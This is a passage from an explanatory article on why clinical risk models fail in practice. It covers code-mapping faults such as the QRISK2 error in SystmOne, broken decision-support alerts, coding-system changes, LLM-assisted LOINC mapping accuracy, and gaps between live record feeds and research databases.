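| Transient ischaemic attack (a brief "mini-stroke") | 56% | 24% |

Neither coded diagnoses nor people's own reports can be taken as the truth. People forget diagnoses, and many would probably call a transient ischaemic attack a stroke, or not mention it. Still, a coded diagnosis of diabetes seems much more dependable than one of stroke.

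Darke and colleagues also found that the published code lists for British research mostly covered only Read version 2. Most of their records came from TPP, whose SystmOne software uses CTV3. A Read version 2 list would have missed any condition that a doctor had recorded with a code found only in CTV3, so the team had to write its own lists. Translating between Read version 2 and CTV3 had already caused the best-documented code fault in a clinical prediction model.

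### The QRISK2 fault

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. ClinRisk developed it, and TPP built it into SystmOne, which about 2,600 general practices used. A doctor could open the calculator with the patient's details already filled in from the record, or clear it and type them in.

TPP gave two causes for the fault, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). Some clinical codes were missing from the tool before TPP integrated it, and TPP then made errors when mapping the Read version 2 codes that QRISK2 uses to the CTV3 codes in SystmOne. Neither the regulator's statement nor NHS England's letter to practices names the codes, so it is unclear which conditions the calculator missed. Some scores were too low and others too high. A missing diagnosis would normally make a score too low, because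 the diagnoses in QRISK2 raise the risk, so the scores that were too high may have come from codes mapped to the wrong condition.

The QRISK2 formula was sound. According to NHS England's letter, reprinted in Pulse's *In full*, the errors affected scores when the calculator took its entries from the record and when practices used QRISK2 in searches to find patients at risk. Scores were correct if a doctor cleared the calculator and typed in every entry, and the online version was unaffected. Anyone could in principle have found the fault by running a few dozen patients through both routes and comparing the scores, but some of the errors had been there since 2009.

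TPP identified the errors in April 2016. GP leaders told Pulse that pop-up messages in SystmOne had already been warning of possible inaccuracy for some months (*Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*). On 29 April practices learned how large the problem was and received lists of patients, which at first went back only to October 2015. The calculator stayed available until May, when the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) directed TPP to disable it. TPP then made new mappings with the MHRA and the health service's data body, and Pulse reported that outside experts had validated the tool. The MHRA (2016) announced on 9 June that the problem was fixed and that the overall risk to patients was low.

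TPP put the number of patients affected at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 per practice. Its reports sorted them into four groups, in the order in which NHS England wanted doctors to review them:

| Priority | Current treatment | Original score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statin | Below 20% | 20% or more, or the patient has a condition that warrants a statin anyway |
| 2 | No statin | Below 10% | 10% to 20% |
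| 3 | Statin | 10% or more | Below 10% |
| 4 | High blood pressure, no medication for it | Below 20% | 20% or more |

These groups don't isolate the effect of the code errors, because the recalculation used each patient's latest data. Someone who scored 9% in 2010 could easily score 13% in 2016 just from being six years older. The groups also leave out people whose wrong scores stayed on the same side of a threshold after recalculation. If the 260,000 to 270,000 people are the ones in these groups, as the figure of about 100 per practice suggests, the number of wrong scores could have been higher or lower. NHS England wrote that tests suggested a fairly small average gap between old and new scores.

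Patients in the third group had been taking a statin, which lowers cholesterol and therefore the score, so nobody could tell what their score would have been without it. NHS England suggested that doctors explain this and let patients choose between staying on the statin and a trial without it, with a new score every year.

The reviews went slowly. According to Pulse's *Half of practices haven't begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores*, about half of the affected practices had not yet opened their lists when NHS England raised the matter with the doctors' union. Pulse also reports that the Department of Health stopped health service organisations from negotiating new contracts with TPP. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) then offered practices £6.50 for each affected patient they assessed, funded by TPP, or at most about £1.75 million in total. Practices had until 31 October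 2017, about 18 months after TPP found the errors, to start any treatment patients needed. None of these documents reports how many people had a heart attack or stroke after a score that was too low.

The incident also made suppliers wary of building calculators into records. NICE now recommends a newer version, QRISK3. Ardens, which makes templates for GP software, decided not to build a QRISK3 calculator that reads the record, and cited the 2016 incident among its reasons. It sends doctors to the QRISK3 website instead. Pulse's *Ongoing QRISK calculator saga impacting patient safety and GP workload, BMA warns* reported in September 2025 that doctors have to type 22 items into that website for each patient. In 2023/24, 92% of scores, about 8 million, still came from QRISK2. Typing avoids mapping faults, but Ardens itself warns that doctors can make errors when copying the values.

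A research team in Leicester that wanted to recalculate QRISK2 scores wrote in LCBRU's *QRisk recalculation discussion* that its hypertension codes were missing and that it was unclear which coding system the software expected. The team planned to submit codes from four systems and see what the software returned.

### Alerts that stopped

Decision-support rules, which prompt doctors to order a test or change a drug, depend on codes just as prediction models do. Their faults are easier to study because hospitals log every alert. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a rule for amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid. The record system suggested a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year.

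In November 2009 the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Wright, one of the hospital's researchers, discovered this by accident in February 2013, when the alert didn't appear for test patients during a demonstration to colleagues. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman et al., 2016) estimates from the alert's normal pattern that it should have fired 33,293 times in that period. It fired 23,519 times, so about 29% of the alerts were missing.

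The number of alerts fell slowly, which helps explain why nobody noticed for more than three years. Patients already taking amiodarone kept code 40 in their records, so the alert still worked for them. New patients got code 7099, but the rule would not have applied to them until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, alerts declined as patients with the old code stopped the drug and new patients started it. A prediction model with amiodarone as an input would have gone wrong sooner, because from the first day it would have treated each new patient as not taking the drug.

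After this discovery, Wright and colleagues plotted the firing rates of all 201 active alerts and found another failure that had gone unnoticed. Someone had apparently added conditions on sex and smoking by mistake to a rule about lead tests for two-year-olds, without specifying which values should match. No patient could meet these conditions, so the rule never fired, and the hospital missed an estimated 176,708 alerts in 850 days.

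An empty drug list caused a rule at a Boston hospital to fire too often. The rule recommended drugs such as aspirin to patients with coronary artery disease who weren't already taking one. After a server restarted, the outside service that classified drugs began reporting that no drugs belonged to this class. The rule then treated every patient with the disease as untreated and fired about 69,600 more times than it should have in 19 days. Users reported the problem almost immediately, but the hospital took several weeks to find the cause. The researchers who studied this failure also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, of whom 24 said that they had learned of such faults from users and 18 said that changes to codes or data fields had contributed. The 29 volunteered through a mailing list, so the survey shows that such faults occurred outside Boston but not how common they were.

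Doctors notice an alert that keeps interrupting them, but they don't notice a missing alert or a risk score that is slightly too low.

The codes for how a patient takes a drug can also cause errors. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faulty alerts from several organisations. A common cause was a value set that included routes by which the drug doesn't reach the whole body. Software using such a value set could count steroid eye drops as systemic steroid treatment, which a model of infection risk might treat as a sign of a weakened immune system.

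### A new record system in 2008

Sometimes a hospital replaces all its codes at once, as the Boston intensive care units did in 2008 when they moved from CareVue software to MetaVision. MIMIC-III, an older version of the MIMIC database, contains records from both, but its public version hides the real dates. Nestor and colleagues got permission to use the year of each admission, so they could train models on earlier patients and test them on later ones.

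Researchers used the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 intensive care stays to predict whether the patient would die in the unit. For each year from 2003 to 2012, they trained four kinds of model on all the earlier years and tested them on that year. One set of models received 181 laboratory results and vital signs under their raw item codes. For the other set, clinical experts grouped the 181 items into 68 concepts, so that items 211 and 220045 both counted as heart rate. The researchers converted the values in each group to one unit and averaged them.

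| Model | Average AUROC, raw codes | Average AUROC, grouped | Largest drop, raw codes | Largest drop, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network for time series) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (similar, designed for missing data) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

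The largest drop is the difference between a model's AUROC in the first test year and in its worst later year. The performance of models trained on raw codes fell sharply in 2008 because they relied on codes, such as item 211, that were missing from new patients' records. The models were retrained every year, but the new codes were at first only a small part of the training data, and most models did not recover quickly. GRU-D began to improve after about two years.

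The usual test, a random split of patients from all years, would have hidden much of the performance lost when the codes changed. When Nestor and colleagues tested this way, the random forest on raw codes had an AUROC of 0.82, because it had seen both sets of codes in training. Its average on future years was 0.76. With grouped codes, the AUROC was 0.86 on the random split and averaged 0.85 on future years.

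Grouping also reduced the share of missing hourly values from more than 90% to 78%, which probably accounts for part of the higher average. The 2008 change was also extreme, and a hospital would presumably notice if a live model lost nearly all its inputs overnight. A change to one drug code, as in the amiodarone case, is easier to miss.

Automatic grouping worked less well than grouping by experts. One automatic method matched the items' written descriptions to a large medical vocabulary, which helped logistic regression and GRU-D to some extent but not the other two models. Grouping by hand is laborious, and the team's groups apply only to this database. They also merge measurements that can differ, such as glucose from a finger prick and from serum.

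According to *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023), researchers can't repeat this test on the newer MIMIC-IV, which leaves out the CareVue data. The paper also reports that none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning in health had tested a model on patients from a later period than its training data.

### From ICD-9 to ICD-10

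American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015. The health news site STAT and researchers at MIT examined how the switch affected models that predict sepsis. Their technical supplement, *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues), describes the methods. The researchers could not get the commercial models, so they built their own from the inputs that two vendors, Epic and Dascena, were known to use. They trained these models on MIMIC-IV patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later patients.

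The Epic-style models used more than 40 inputs. Nine of these were diagnoses, such as diabetes, hypertension and chronic kidney disease, which the software identified by ICD codes. The team then removed these nine and retrained the models.

| Epic-style model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, all inputs | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network, no ICD codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
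| Logistic regression, all inputs | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression, no ICD codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

With the ICD codes, the neural network's AUROC was hardly better than chance by 2017–2019. Its training data contained only ICD-9 codes, so every patient with ICD-10 codes appeared to have none of the nine conditions. Without the diagnoses, its AUROC fell by only 0.045.

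Yang and colleagues conclude that the coding change was a major cause of the decline in the Epic-style models. Their figures support this for the neural network but not for the logistic regression, which lost 0.08 both with the codes and without them. A logistic regression adds a fixed amount for each diagnosis, so when all nine disappear it loses only those amounts. A neural network can respond much less predictably to a combination of inputs that was rare in training. The rest of the decline probably has other causes. For example, the hospital took fewer microbiology samples in the first hours of a stay. The definition of sepsis depends partly on when doctors order these samples, so the recorded time of onset moved later.

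The supplement's list of inputs appears to contain two value-set errors. It identifies the red blood cell count only by item 833, which looks like a CareVue number. MIMIC-IV has no CareVue data, so this input was probably blank for every patient. For the "segmented neutrophil count", which normally means ordinary mature white cells, the list uses a result for hypersegmented neutrophils, an abnormal form. Neither is likely to have changed the findings much.

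### From Read codes to SNOMED CT

When British general practices moved from Read codes to SNOMED CT, the change affected the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which pays practices partly according to how they treat patients on disease registers. These registers depend on value sets, as a model's inputs do. GP Contract's *EMIS and QOF Business Rules v39* describes the first version of the QOF rules to use SNOMED CT.

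A SNOMED CT value set can consist of a concept and everything beneath it in the hierarchy. The new rules put patients with post-concussion syndrome on the dementia register because post-concussion disorder was listed beneath dementia and nobody had excluded it. People who define value sets this way depend on a hierarchy that others maintain and that changes twice a year.

Translating codes from Read to SNOMED CT and back caused another fault. The Read code H30 meant "bronchitis unspecified", but doctors could also select it under the name "recurrent wheezy bronchitis". The two names had different equivalents in SNOMED CT, and only the second belonged on the register for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Because practices had not yet switched to SNOMED CT, EMIS translated the new rules back into Read, where both names shared one code, so everyone with that code went on the COPD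 register. For similar reasons, patients recorded as tired all the time ended up on the depression register.

Value sets continue to change after such a switch. Ardens' *QOF and IIF Code Group Updates* (2024) reports that when the health service's drug dictionary mapped many medicines to new SNOMED codes, patients who were taking the right drugs appeared to be untreated. This affected at least nine of the scheme's measures, including some for diabetes, heart failure and stroke. It also reports that practices had found patients without a learning disability on the learning disability register. One cause was incorrect record entries of "dysequilibrium syndrome", a rare genetic disease that the value set correctly includes. Doctors may have picked the term for ordinary dizziness.

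### How accurately people and software map laboratory tests

Mapping laboratory tests to LOINC is difficult because each LOINC code combines six attributes, including the substance, the type of sample and the way the laboratory measures it. A local name such as "glucose" gives only one of them. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson point out that the rest may be in the unit, the order name or the device description. Their software changed some codes to match the unit.

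Hospitals often leave tests unmapped or choose different codes for the same test. In a Taiwanese project with 53 hospitals, *Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC®) Applied to Microbiology* reports that about 82% of the mapping was complete. It made no difference whether hospital staff or an outside company did the mapping. In the United States, *Encoding laboratory testing data* compared the codes used at five medical centres with those the makers of the test equipment recommend. For 136 of 331 tests (41%), the centre used a different code, and the centres differed greatly from one another.

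Code mismatches vary in severity. Confusing whole blood with plasma is a smaller error because the substance measured is the same, though glucose is about 11% higher in plasma. Confusing blood with urine is far worse, because creatinine is roughly a hundred times more concentrated in urine. *Assessing the harmonization of structured electronic health record data to reference terminologies* therefore grades mismatches by severity. It compares the original name of each test or drug with the description of its assigned code, and counts how many names share a code and how many codes share a name. To limit the work, it covers only the 200 most frequent names of each type.

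Language models can now do much of this mapping. In most systems, a search program lists likely codes and a language model picks one. *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability*, published in 2026, tested one such system, LabBridge, on laboratory tests from a Chinese hospital and from MIMIC. LabBridge chose the right LOINC code about 90% of the time in both. In roughly half of the failures, the search program had not found the right code.

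The study also counted major errors, such as choosing a different substance, or urine instead of blood. With the best language models, the rate of major errors was below 9% for MIMIC and below 12% for the Chinese data. These limits are close to the overall error rate of 10%, so major errors could make up a large share of the mistakes.

*Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 33 language models chose primary care codes for 437 clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of chosen codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that were chosen, and has a maximum of 1. Twenty-eight models scored above 0.8 and ten above 0.85. Improving the search step raised scores by up to 4 points. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review from October 2026,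 describes a test by Yu and colleagues in which three chatbots mapped 75 laboratory tests to LOINC. The share of complete matches varied widely between the chatbots, and many of the partial matches had the wrong measurement method.

Some accuracy figures for code mapping count near matches as correct. *Representation learning to advance multi-institutional studies with electronic health record data* (2025) mapped local laboratory codes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to LOINC, with the best results after GPT-4 had revised the mappings. It counted a mapping as correct even if it reached only the parent or a sibling of the right code. That is adequate for research that needs only the general kind of test, but a sibling code may describe a different sample or unit, which matters for a model with a fixed coefficient.

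Mapping one version of ICD to another is difficult partly because an old code may correspond to several new ones or to none. *Managing Map Cardinality in Automatic Disease Classification Mapping* (2026) found that numerically comparing the meanings of code descriptions was not enough, even when the software checked each match in both directions. Adding a language model to choose among the candidates gave a better balance between wrong matches and missed ones.

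Companies have since replaced most of the language models in these studies, so current error rates are probably lower. But a better model can't recover information that the record doesn't contain. If a laboratory lists a test only as "glucose", someone has to ask the laboratory which sample the test uses.

### How much error a model can tolerate

Mapping accuracy of 90% would be too low for the inputs of a clinical model. If a model uses 20 laboratory tests and each mapping is 90% likely to be correct, two will be wrong on average, and the chance that all 20 are correct is only 12%. At 99% per test, that chance is 82%. Raising it to 95% requires about 99.7% per test. These figures assume that errors are independent and that all tests are equally hard to map, but common tests are probably easier.

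A wrong mapping affects every patient whose result has that code, so the only sensible target for a model's laboratory inputs is no known mapping errors. This is achievable because a hospital may have thousands of local codes, but a model uses perhaps a few dozen. A language model can propose the mappings, and a person who knows the laboratory can check each one.

Value sets for diagnoses are rarely perfect, even in the development data. As with noisy measurements, the errors do little harm if they are the same in development and use. QDiabetes, a model for the ten-year risk of diabetes, still ranked people well when Darke and colleagues ran it on UK Biobank records with imperfectly coded diagnoses. Its simplest version had a c-statistic of 0.832 in women, compared with 0.834 in its original validation, and 0.781 in men, compared with 0.814.

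The ranking and the average risk can both look acceptable while individual patients get the wrong result. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have diabetes and everyone's other inputs are the same. The earlier model gives a risk of 13% with diabetes and 7% without it.

| Share of diabetes patients whose code is missing from the value set | Patients given 7% instead of 13% | Heart attacks the model predicts | Change in total |
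|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 761 | – |
| 1% | 10 | 760 | −0.1% |
| 10% | 100 | 755 | −0.8% |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | −8% |

In a population of 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom have diabetes, a model might predict a risk of 13% for those with diabetes and 7% for the rest. If the diabetes input failed completely, the total predicted risk would fall by only 8%, which a hospital could easily mistake for ordinary variation, but 1,000 people would drop below the 10% threshold for statins. A wrongly included code can cause the opposite error. If it applied to 1% of the 9,000 people without diabetes, 90 of them would get a predicted risk of 13% instead of 7%.

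A tolerable error rate for a value set therefore depends on how many patients the hospital will accept on the wrong side of a treatment threshold, and on how much the input adds to the risk. Missing 10% of the codes may not matter for an input that hardly changes the risk, but for one that doubles the odds, missing even 1% means 10 wrong decisions per 10,000 patients in this example. The affected patients are often those whose records came from a particular clinic or an older coding system.

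## Live record feeds and research databases

Even when the definitions, units and codes of a model's inputs match, the development data and the live system can contain different values for the same patient at the same moment. Researchers seldom query the software that doctors and nurses use, because large queries could disrupt it. Instead, hospitals copy the record into a research database, and developers fit their models to the copy. A model in use reads a live feed that comes much more directly from the original record.

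*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes how records reach the research database at the University of Michigan's hospital. A nightly job copies most of the record from Epic's working database to a second database, and another job, run at varying times, copies it to the research database. An entry usually takes between a day and a week to arrive, which is too slow for a model that scores patients every day. The team therefore built a faster route that delivers current drugs, vital signs and ward locations within eight hours, the length of a typical nursing shift.

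The live system still took each patient's older history from the research database, so a single prediction combined tables that the hospital refreshed at different times. If a patient went home on Monday and came back on Thursday, the drug records from the earlier stay might not have reached the research database yet, so the system had to look for them in the live tables.

### Entries that change after the event

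A research database holds the completed record of a hospital stay, while a live feed holds only what staff have entered so far. The examples in the table are based on cases that Albu et al. and Ötles et al. describe.

| Event | In the research database | In the live feed at 9:00 that day |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse checks a wound at about 8:20 and records it at 10:13 | Check at 8:20 | No entry |
| A nurse does a task at 9:12, records it at 11:31 and leaves the planned time in place | Task at 8:00 | No entry |
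| A laboratory finds bacteria in a blood sample a day after a nurse took it | Positive result, often under the time of the sample | No result |
| A laboratory system marks a result as abnormal some hours after filing it | Result with the mark | Result without the mark |
| A doctor orders a drug and cancels it at noon | Cancelled order | Active order |

In the second row, the time in the research database is more than an hour before the task happened. Albu and colleagues suggest looking for large numbers of entries exactly on the hour, which often mean that the software filled in a planned time.

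Some timestamps can also be later than the time a value became available, because many extracts keep only the time of the last change to an entry. If a doctor could read a preliminary result at 10:00 and a biologist confirmed it at 15:00, the research database may show it at 15:00. For those five hours, a model in development would lack a value that the live system had.

Admission status can also change, since American hospitals can keep a patient under observation for a day or more before formally admitting them. The Michigan team had identified inpatients in the development data by a code for the type of stay. Because that code can change mid-stay, they switched for live use to the hospital's census, which lists who is currently in a bed.

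The period an extract covers can also create a mismatch. If the extract starts in 2014, a patient admitted that year seems to have no earlier illnesses, while the live system can search older records.

Developers can also introduce differences between development and live data when they clean the data. A sensor that slips out of place may record a body temperature of 32°C for a few minutes. In the research database, this reading is easy to recognise as false because the readings before and after it are normal. The live system receives it before the next reading exists. Albu and colleagues therefore advise correcting a value using only earlier ones, or using the highest temperature in the past 24 hours, which a brief dip doesn't affect. They also warn against correcting errors by hand, because nobody can repeat such corrections on live data.

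### Training on values that arrive too late

Backdated entries let a model train on information it will not have when it scores a patient. Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 patients at 9:00, and 100 of them will deteriorate within a day. The model's only input is whether the record contains a low blood pressure reading taken before 9:00. Nurses type in half of these readings after 9:00 but enter the time they took them.

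| | Research database | Live feed at 9:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who will deteriorate and have a low reading | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Other patients with a low reading | 36 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Actual risk without a low reading | 4.4% (40 of 904) | 7.4% (70 of 952) |
| Risk the model gives without a low reading | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Cases the model predicts in total | 100 | 72 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.64 |

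Nearly every reading had arrived in the research database, so the model correctly rated a patient without a low reading as fairly safe. In the live feed, many patients have no reading only because a nurse has not typed it in yet. Testing the model on other patients from the research database would not reveal the problem, since their entries are backdated in the same way. Real delays could do more harm than in this example if nurses chart later when a patient is very ill and needs their attention.

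Albu and colleagues recommend using the time a value entered the system for inputs, and the time that best reflects the patient's condition for outcomes, such as when a nurse took the blood sample. If an extract has no entry times, developers can assume that each value arrived at the end of the shift or day. This prevents leakage, but the model then trains without some values that it would have in live use.

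Diagnosis codes are the extreme case, because hospitals finalise them after the patient has left. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, found that 40.2% of published models for outcomes during a hospital stay used codes from that same stay as inputs. The team then used data on 180,640 patients to train models that predicted death in hospital from such codes. The models were highly accurate, but their most important codes included those for brain death and palliative care, which no live system could have received in time for a useful prediction.

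### The Michigan study

Most studies that compare a model's live performance with its earlier test results cannot show whether the patients or the data path caused the difference. Ötles and colleagues designed their study to separate these two causes. Their model estimates a hospital patient's daily risk of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, often after antibiotics.

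They fitted a logistic regression to 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017, in which 1,589 patients developed the infection. The model has 8,070 binary inputs. The team split numerical values into fifths, so one input might be 1 only if a laboratory result was in the highest fifth. About two-thirds of the inputs describe drugs from the current stay or the 90 days before it.

From 10 July 2020 to 30 June 2021, the model scored patients daily from the live feed, and clinicians did not see the results. This period included 26,864 stays and 188 infections. Afterwards, the team extracted data for the same stays from the research database and ran the model on them. They also tested it on the previous year's patients, using data from the same database.

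| | Research database, 2019–20 | Research database, 2020–21 | Live feed, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 25,341 | 26,864 | 26,864 |
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

The AUROC was 0.011 lower live than in the previous year's test. The re-extracted data divide this gap into two effects:

- time: 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005
- infrastructure, meaning the data path: 0.783 − 0.767 = +0.016

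The two add up to 0.011. A positive number is a loss, so the negative one means that, with the research data, the model ranked the patients of 2020–21 slightly better than those of the year before. Switching to the live feed more than cancelled this gain. The improvement is surprising for a pandemic year. Ötles and colleagues suggest that stricter precautions reduced the spread of the infection between patients and the remaining cases were easier to predict.

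None of these differences is statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the whole gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so the data are compatible with no loss. The calculation may overstate the uncertainty in the infrastructure effect, however, because the team resampled each dataset independently even though the live and re-extracted datasets contain the same patients. Resampling the same patients in both datasets would probably have given a narrower interval.

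Calibration worsened mainly with time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. It rose by 0.023 between the two years and by only another 0.003 with the live feed. Both years' scores are very poor for an outcome this rare. Giving every patient a risk of 0.7% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.007. A score of 0.163 means that typical predictions were around 40%, so the model's output was useful for ranking patients but not as a probability. (The team used each patient's highest daily prediction, which pushes the figures up.)

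Of the patients above an alert threshold fixed in advance, 3.6% developed the infection in the first year and 2.6% in the live year. A hospital that had switched on the alerts would have had more false alarms for each real case in the live year.

### Which inputs differed

The team compared every input for every patient on every day. Of the 8,070 inputs, 6,178 (77%) differed between the live feed and the research database at least once, and 1,612 (20%) differed in more than 1% of cases. The underlying values probably differed more often, because a changed laboratory result counted as a difference only if it moved into a different quintile.

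The predictions for each stay were still similar, with a correlation of 0.9. They differed by more than 0.5 in 46 stays, and 41 of those included many days on which the live system did not run. A fault in the feed of admissions and transfers had stopped the system on 10 of the 356 days. Some of the infrastructure effect therefore probably came from ordinary breakdowns.

To find out which differences mattered, the researchers replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the research database's version and recalculated the AUROC for the period up to 21 December 2020.

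| Group of inputs replaced | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.769 |
| Drugs in the past 90 days | 0.787 |
| Drugs in the current stay | 0.774 |
| Locations in the hospital | 0.772 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 |
| Past diagnoses | 0.767 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 |

Drug history made by far the largest difference. The live system had to combine data from the research database and the live tables to cover the 90 days. It also had to decide which earlier visits counted as inpatient stays, which depends on the code that can change. The other changes in the table are small enough to be due to chance.

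Ötles and colleagues distinguish faults they could repair from changes that are part of how hospitals keep records. Both data paths received the same ward locations but processed them with different code, so using one program for both would remove the difference. Doctors will keep changing drug orders, so the team replaced orders with records of the drugs nurses had given, which arrive later but rarely change.

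The study covers one model in one hospital. The loss of 0.016 may be small partly because the model's thousands of overlapping inputs can compensate for one another. A model with ten inputs has fewer others to compensate when one arrives late.

### Stanford's DEPLOYR

*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software that Stanford built to run researchers' models inside its record system. Developers train on STARR, a research database of records, with names removed, from more than 2.4 million patients between 2009 and 2021. Live inputs come directly from Epic's working database.

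When a doctor signs an order, for example, Epic sends the patient's identifier to the program that runs the model. The program requests the patient's diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results and uses mappings that the developers wrote to convert them into the inputs the model was trained on. It then calculates the risk and can return it to the patient's chart. Models can also run at fixed intervals for a whole ward.

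Mappings reconcile the names and codes of the two sources, but they cannot supply a value that nobody has entered yet. Developers also have to include in the training data the kinds of patients that the trigger will select. If they exclude patients because of something known only after the prediction, such as a later diagnosis, the live model will score patients of a kind missing from its training data.

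Corbin and colleagues tested DEPLOYR with 12 models that predict, when a doctor orders a blood test, whether the result will be abnormal. The aim is to avoid unnecessary tests. They trained and tested the models on orders from 2015 to 2021, then ran them from 11 January to 15 February 2023 without showing the predictions to doctors. All 12 had a lower AUROC on live data. The average fell from 0.79 to 0.74. The smallest drop was 0.01, for calcium, and the largest was 0.08, for sodium.

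The researchers give three possible reasons: changes in the patients, inputs that were available in the research database but not yet in the live one, and imperfect mappings. They can't separate these with their data. Patients with a magnesium test were on average 53 years old in the research data and 62 in the live run, so the patients did change. To measure the effect of the data path, the team would have had to extract the live patients' data again from STARR, as the Michigan team did with its own research database.

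### Comparisons since then

Researchers in London have since shown that the gap can change which model a hospital should choose. Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed*, forecast how many patients would need an intensive care bed after planned surgery at three hospital sites. Their simple model used 31 routine inputs, such as age, laboratory results and the planned length of the operation. A fuller model with 38 inputs could also use booking forms and notes from assessments before surgery.

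Both models were trained and tested on 38,656 operations from 2019 to 2023, then run live for three weeks in 2024. The table gives the typical error, in beds, of the forecasts one day before surgery and of the hospital's existing system, which counts the beds staff have requested.

| | Simple model | Fuller model | Bed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, past data | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Site A, live | 1.28 | 1.37 | 1.64 |
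| Site B, past data | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| Site B, live | 1.46 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| Site C, past data | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Site C, live | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.16 |

On past data, the bed requests beat both models at every site, so the hospital would have had no reason to use either model. In live use, the simple model performed best at sites A and C, which carry out 72% of the operations. The fuller model did worse than the simple one at all three sites.

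The assessment and booking fields were 85–95% complete in the past data but 45–55% complete in the live data, probably because staff fill in forms late. Laboratory results and details of the operation were 90–95% complete in both. The live test was short, with 710 operations and 81 admissions to intensive care, and Hunter and colleagues could not calculate confidence intervals for the bed forecasts. But the difference in completeness is too large to be chance.

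Using fewer inputs can reduce a model's performance. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a model for predicting death after surgery that was cut from 58 inputs to 32 for live use. The smaller model had an AUROC of 0.874 live, compared with 0.925 for the full version. This comparison does not separate the effect of fewer inputs from that of live data.

Performance does not always drop much when a model moves to live data. Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, evaluated models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury that a software company had installed in three German hospitals. The average AUROC on the day of discharge was 0.942 on live data and 0.948 on past data. Most of the record is complete by then, so this is when the two results are most likely to agree.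 At the end of the first day, the AUROC of one hospital's delirium model was 0.809 on live data, compared with 0.853 on past data. The company had shortened some patients' records before training to help the models handle incomplete data.

Most of the paper's authors work for the company. The paper also seems to misprint its average AUROC at admission on past data. It gives 0.830, slightly below the live figure of 0.831, but its overall averages are consistent only with 0.840.

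Models that read text can also lose accuracy. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer treatment. It was less accurate on 884 notes from a live run in 2025 than in earlier tests. The researchers attributed the drop to changes in the patients and in how doctors write.

### Missing values when the model runs

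A regression model cannot calculate a risk if any input is missing. Replacing a missing value with an estimate is called imputation. The imputation method that developers use on a research database may be impossible to apply to a single patient at the bedside.

Multiple imputation, which QCovid's developers used, is the standard way to fill in missing values in medical research. It has to estimate each missing value from the outcome as well as the patient's other data. Otherwise, the imputed values are less strongly related to the outcome than real values are, which biases the model's coefficients. When the model scores a new patient, the outcome is not yet known, so the imputation cannot use it. The live system would also need the original imputation models or data, which developers do not always share.

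Hospitals tend to fill in missing values with simpler methods, such as using the average. QCovid's national run used fixed defaults. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) gives QRISK as another example. QRISK's developers used multiple imputation that included the outcome, but the calculator fills in missing values with averages.

The team simulated what happens when the methods differ. Their model had two inputs, each with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a coefficient of 0.5, and about 20% of patients had the outcome. In the scenarios they show in detail, the inputs had a correlation of 0.75 and one was missing for half the patients.

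Suppose a patient's known input is 2, far above average, and the other input is missing. Because the inputs are correlated, the best guess for the missing one is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. With an intercept of about −1.6, the sum in the exponent is −1.6 + 1.0 + 0.75 = 0.15, and the risk is 54%. If the software fills the gap with the average, 0, the sum is −0.6 and the risk is 35%. If the developers had also filled gaps with the average, the fitting procedure would have given the known input a larger coefficient to compensate. Predictions for patients with complete data would then have been less accurate, because the same coefficient applies to everyone.

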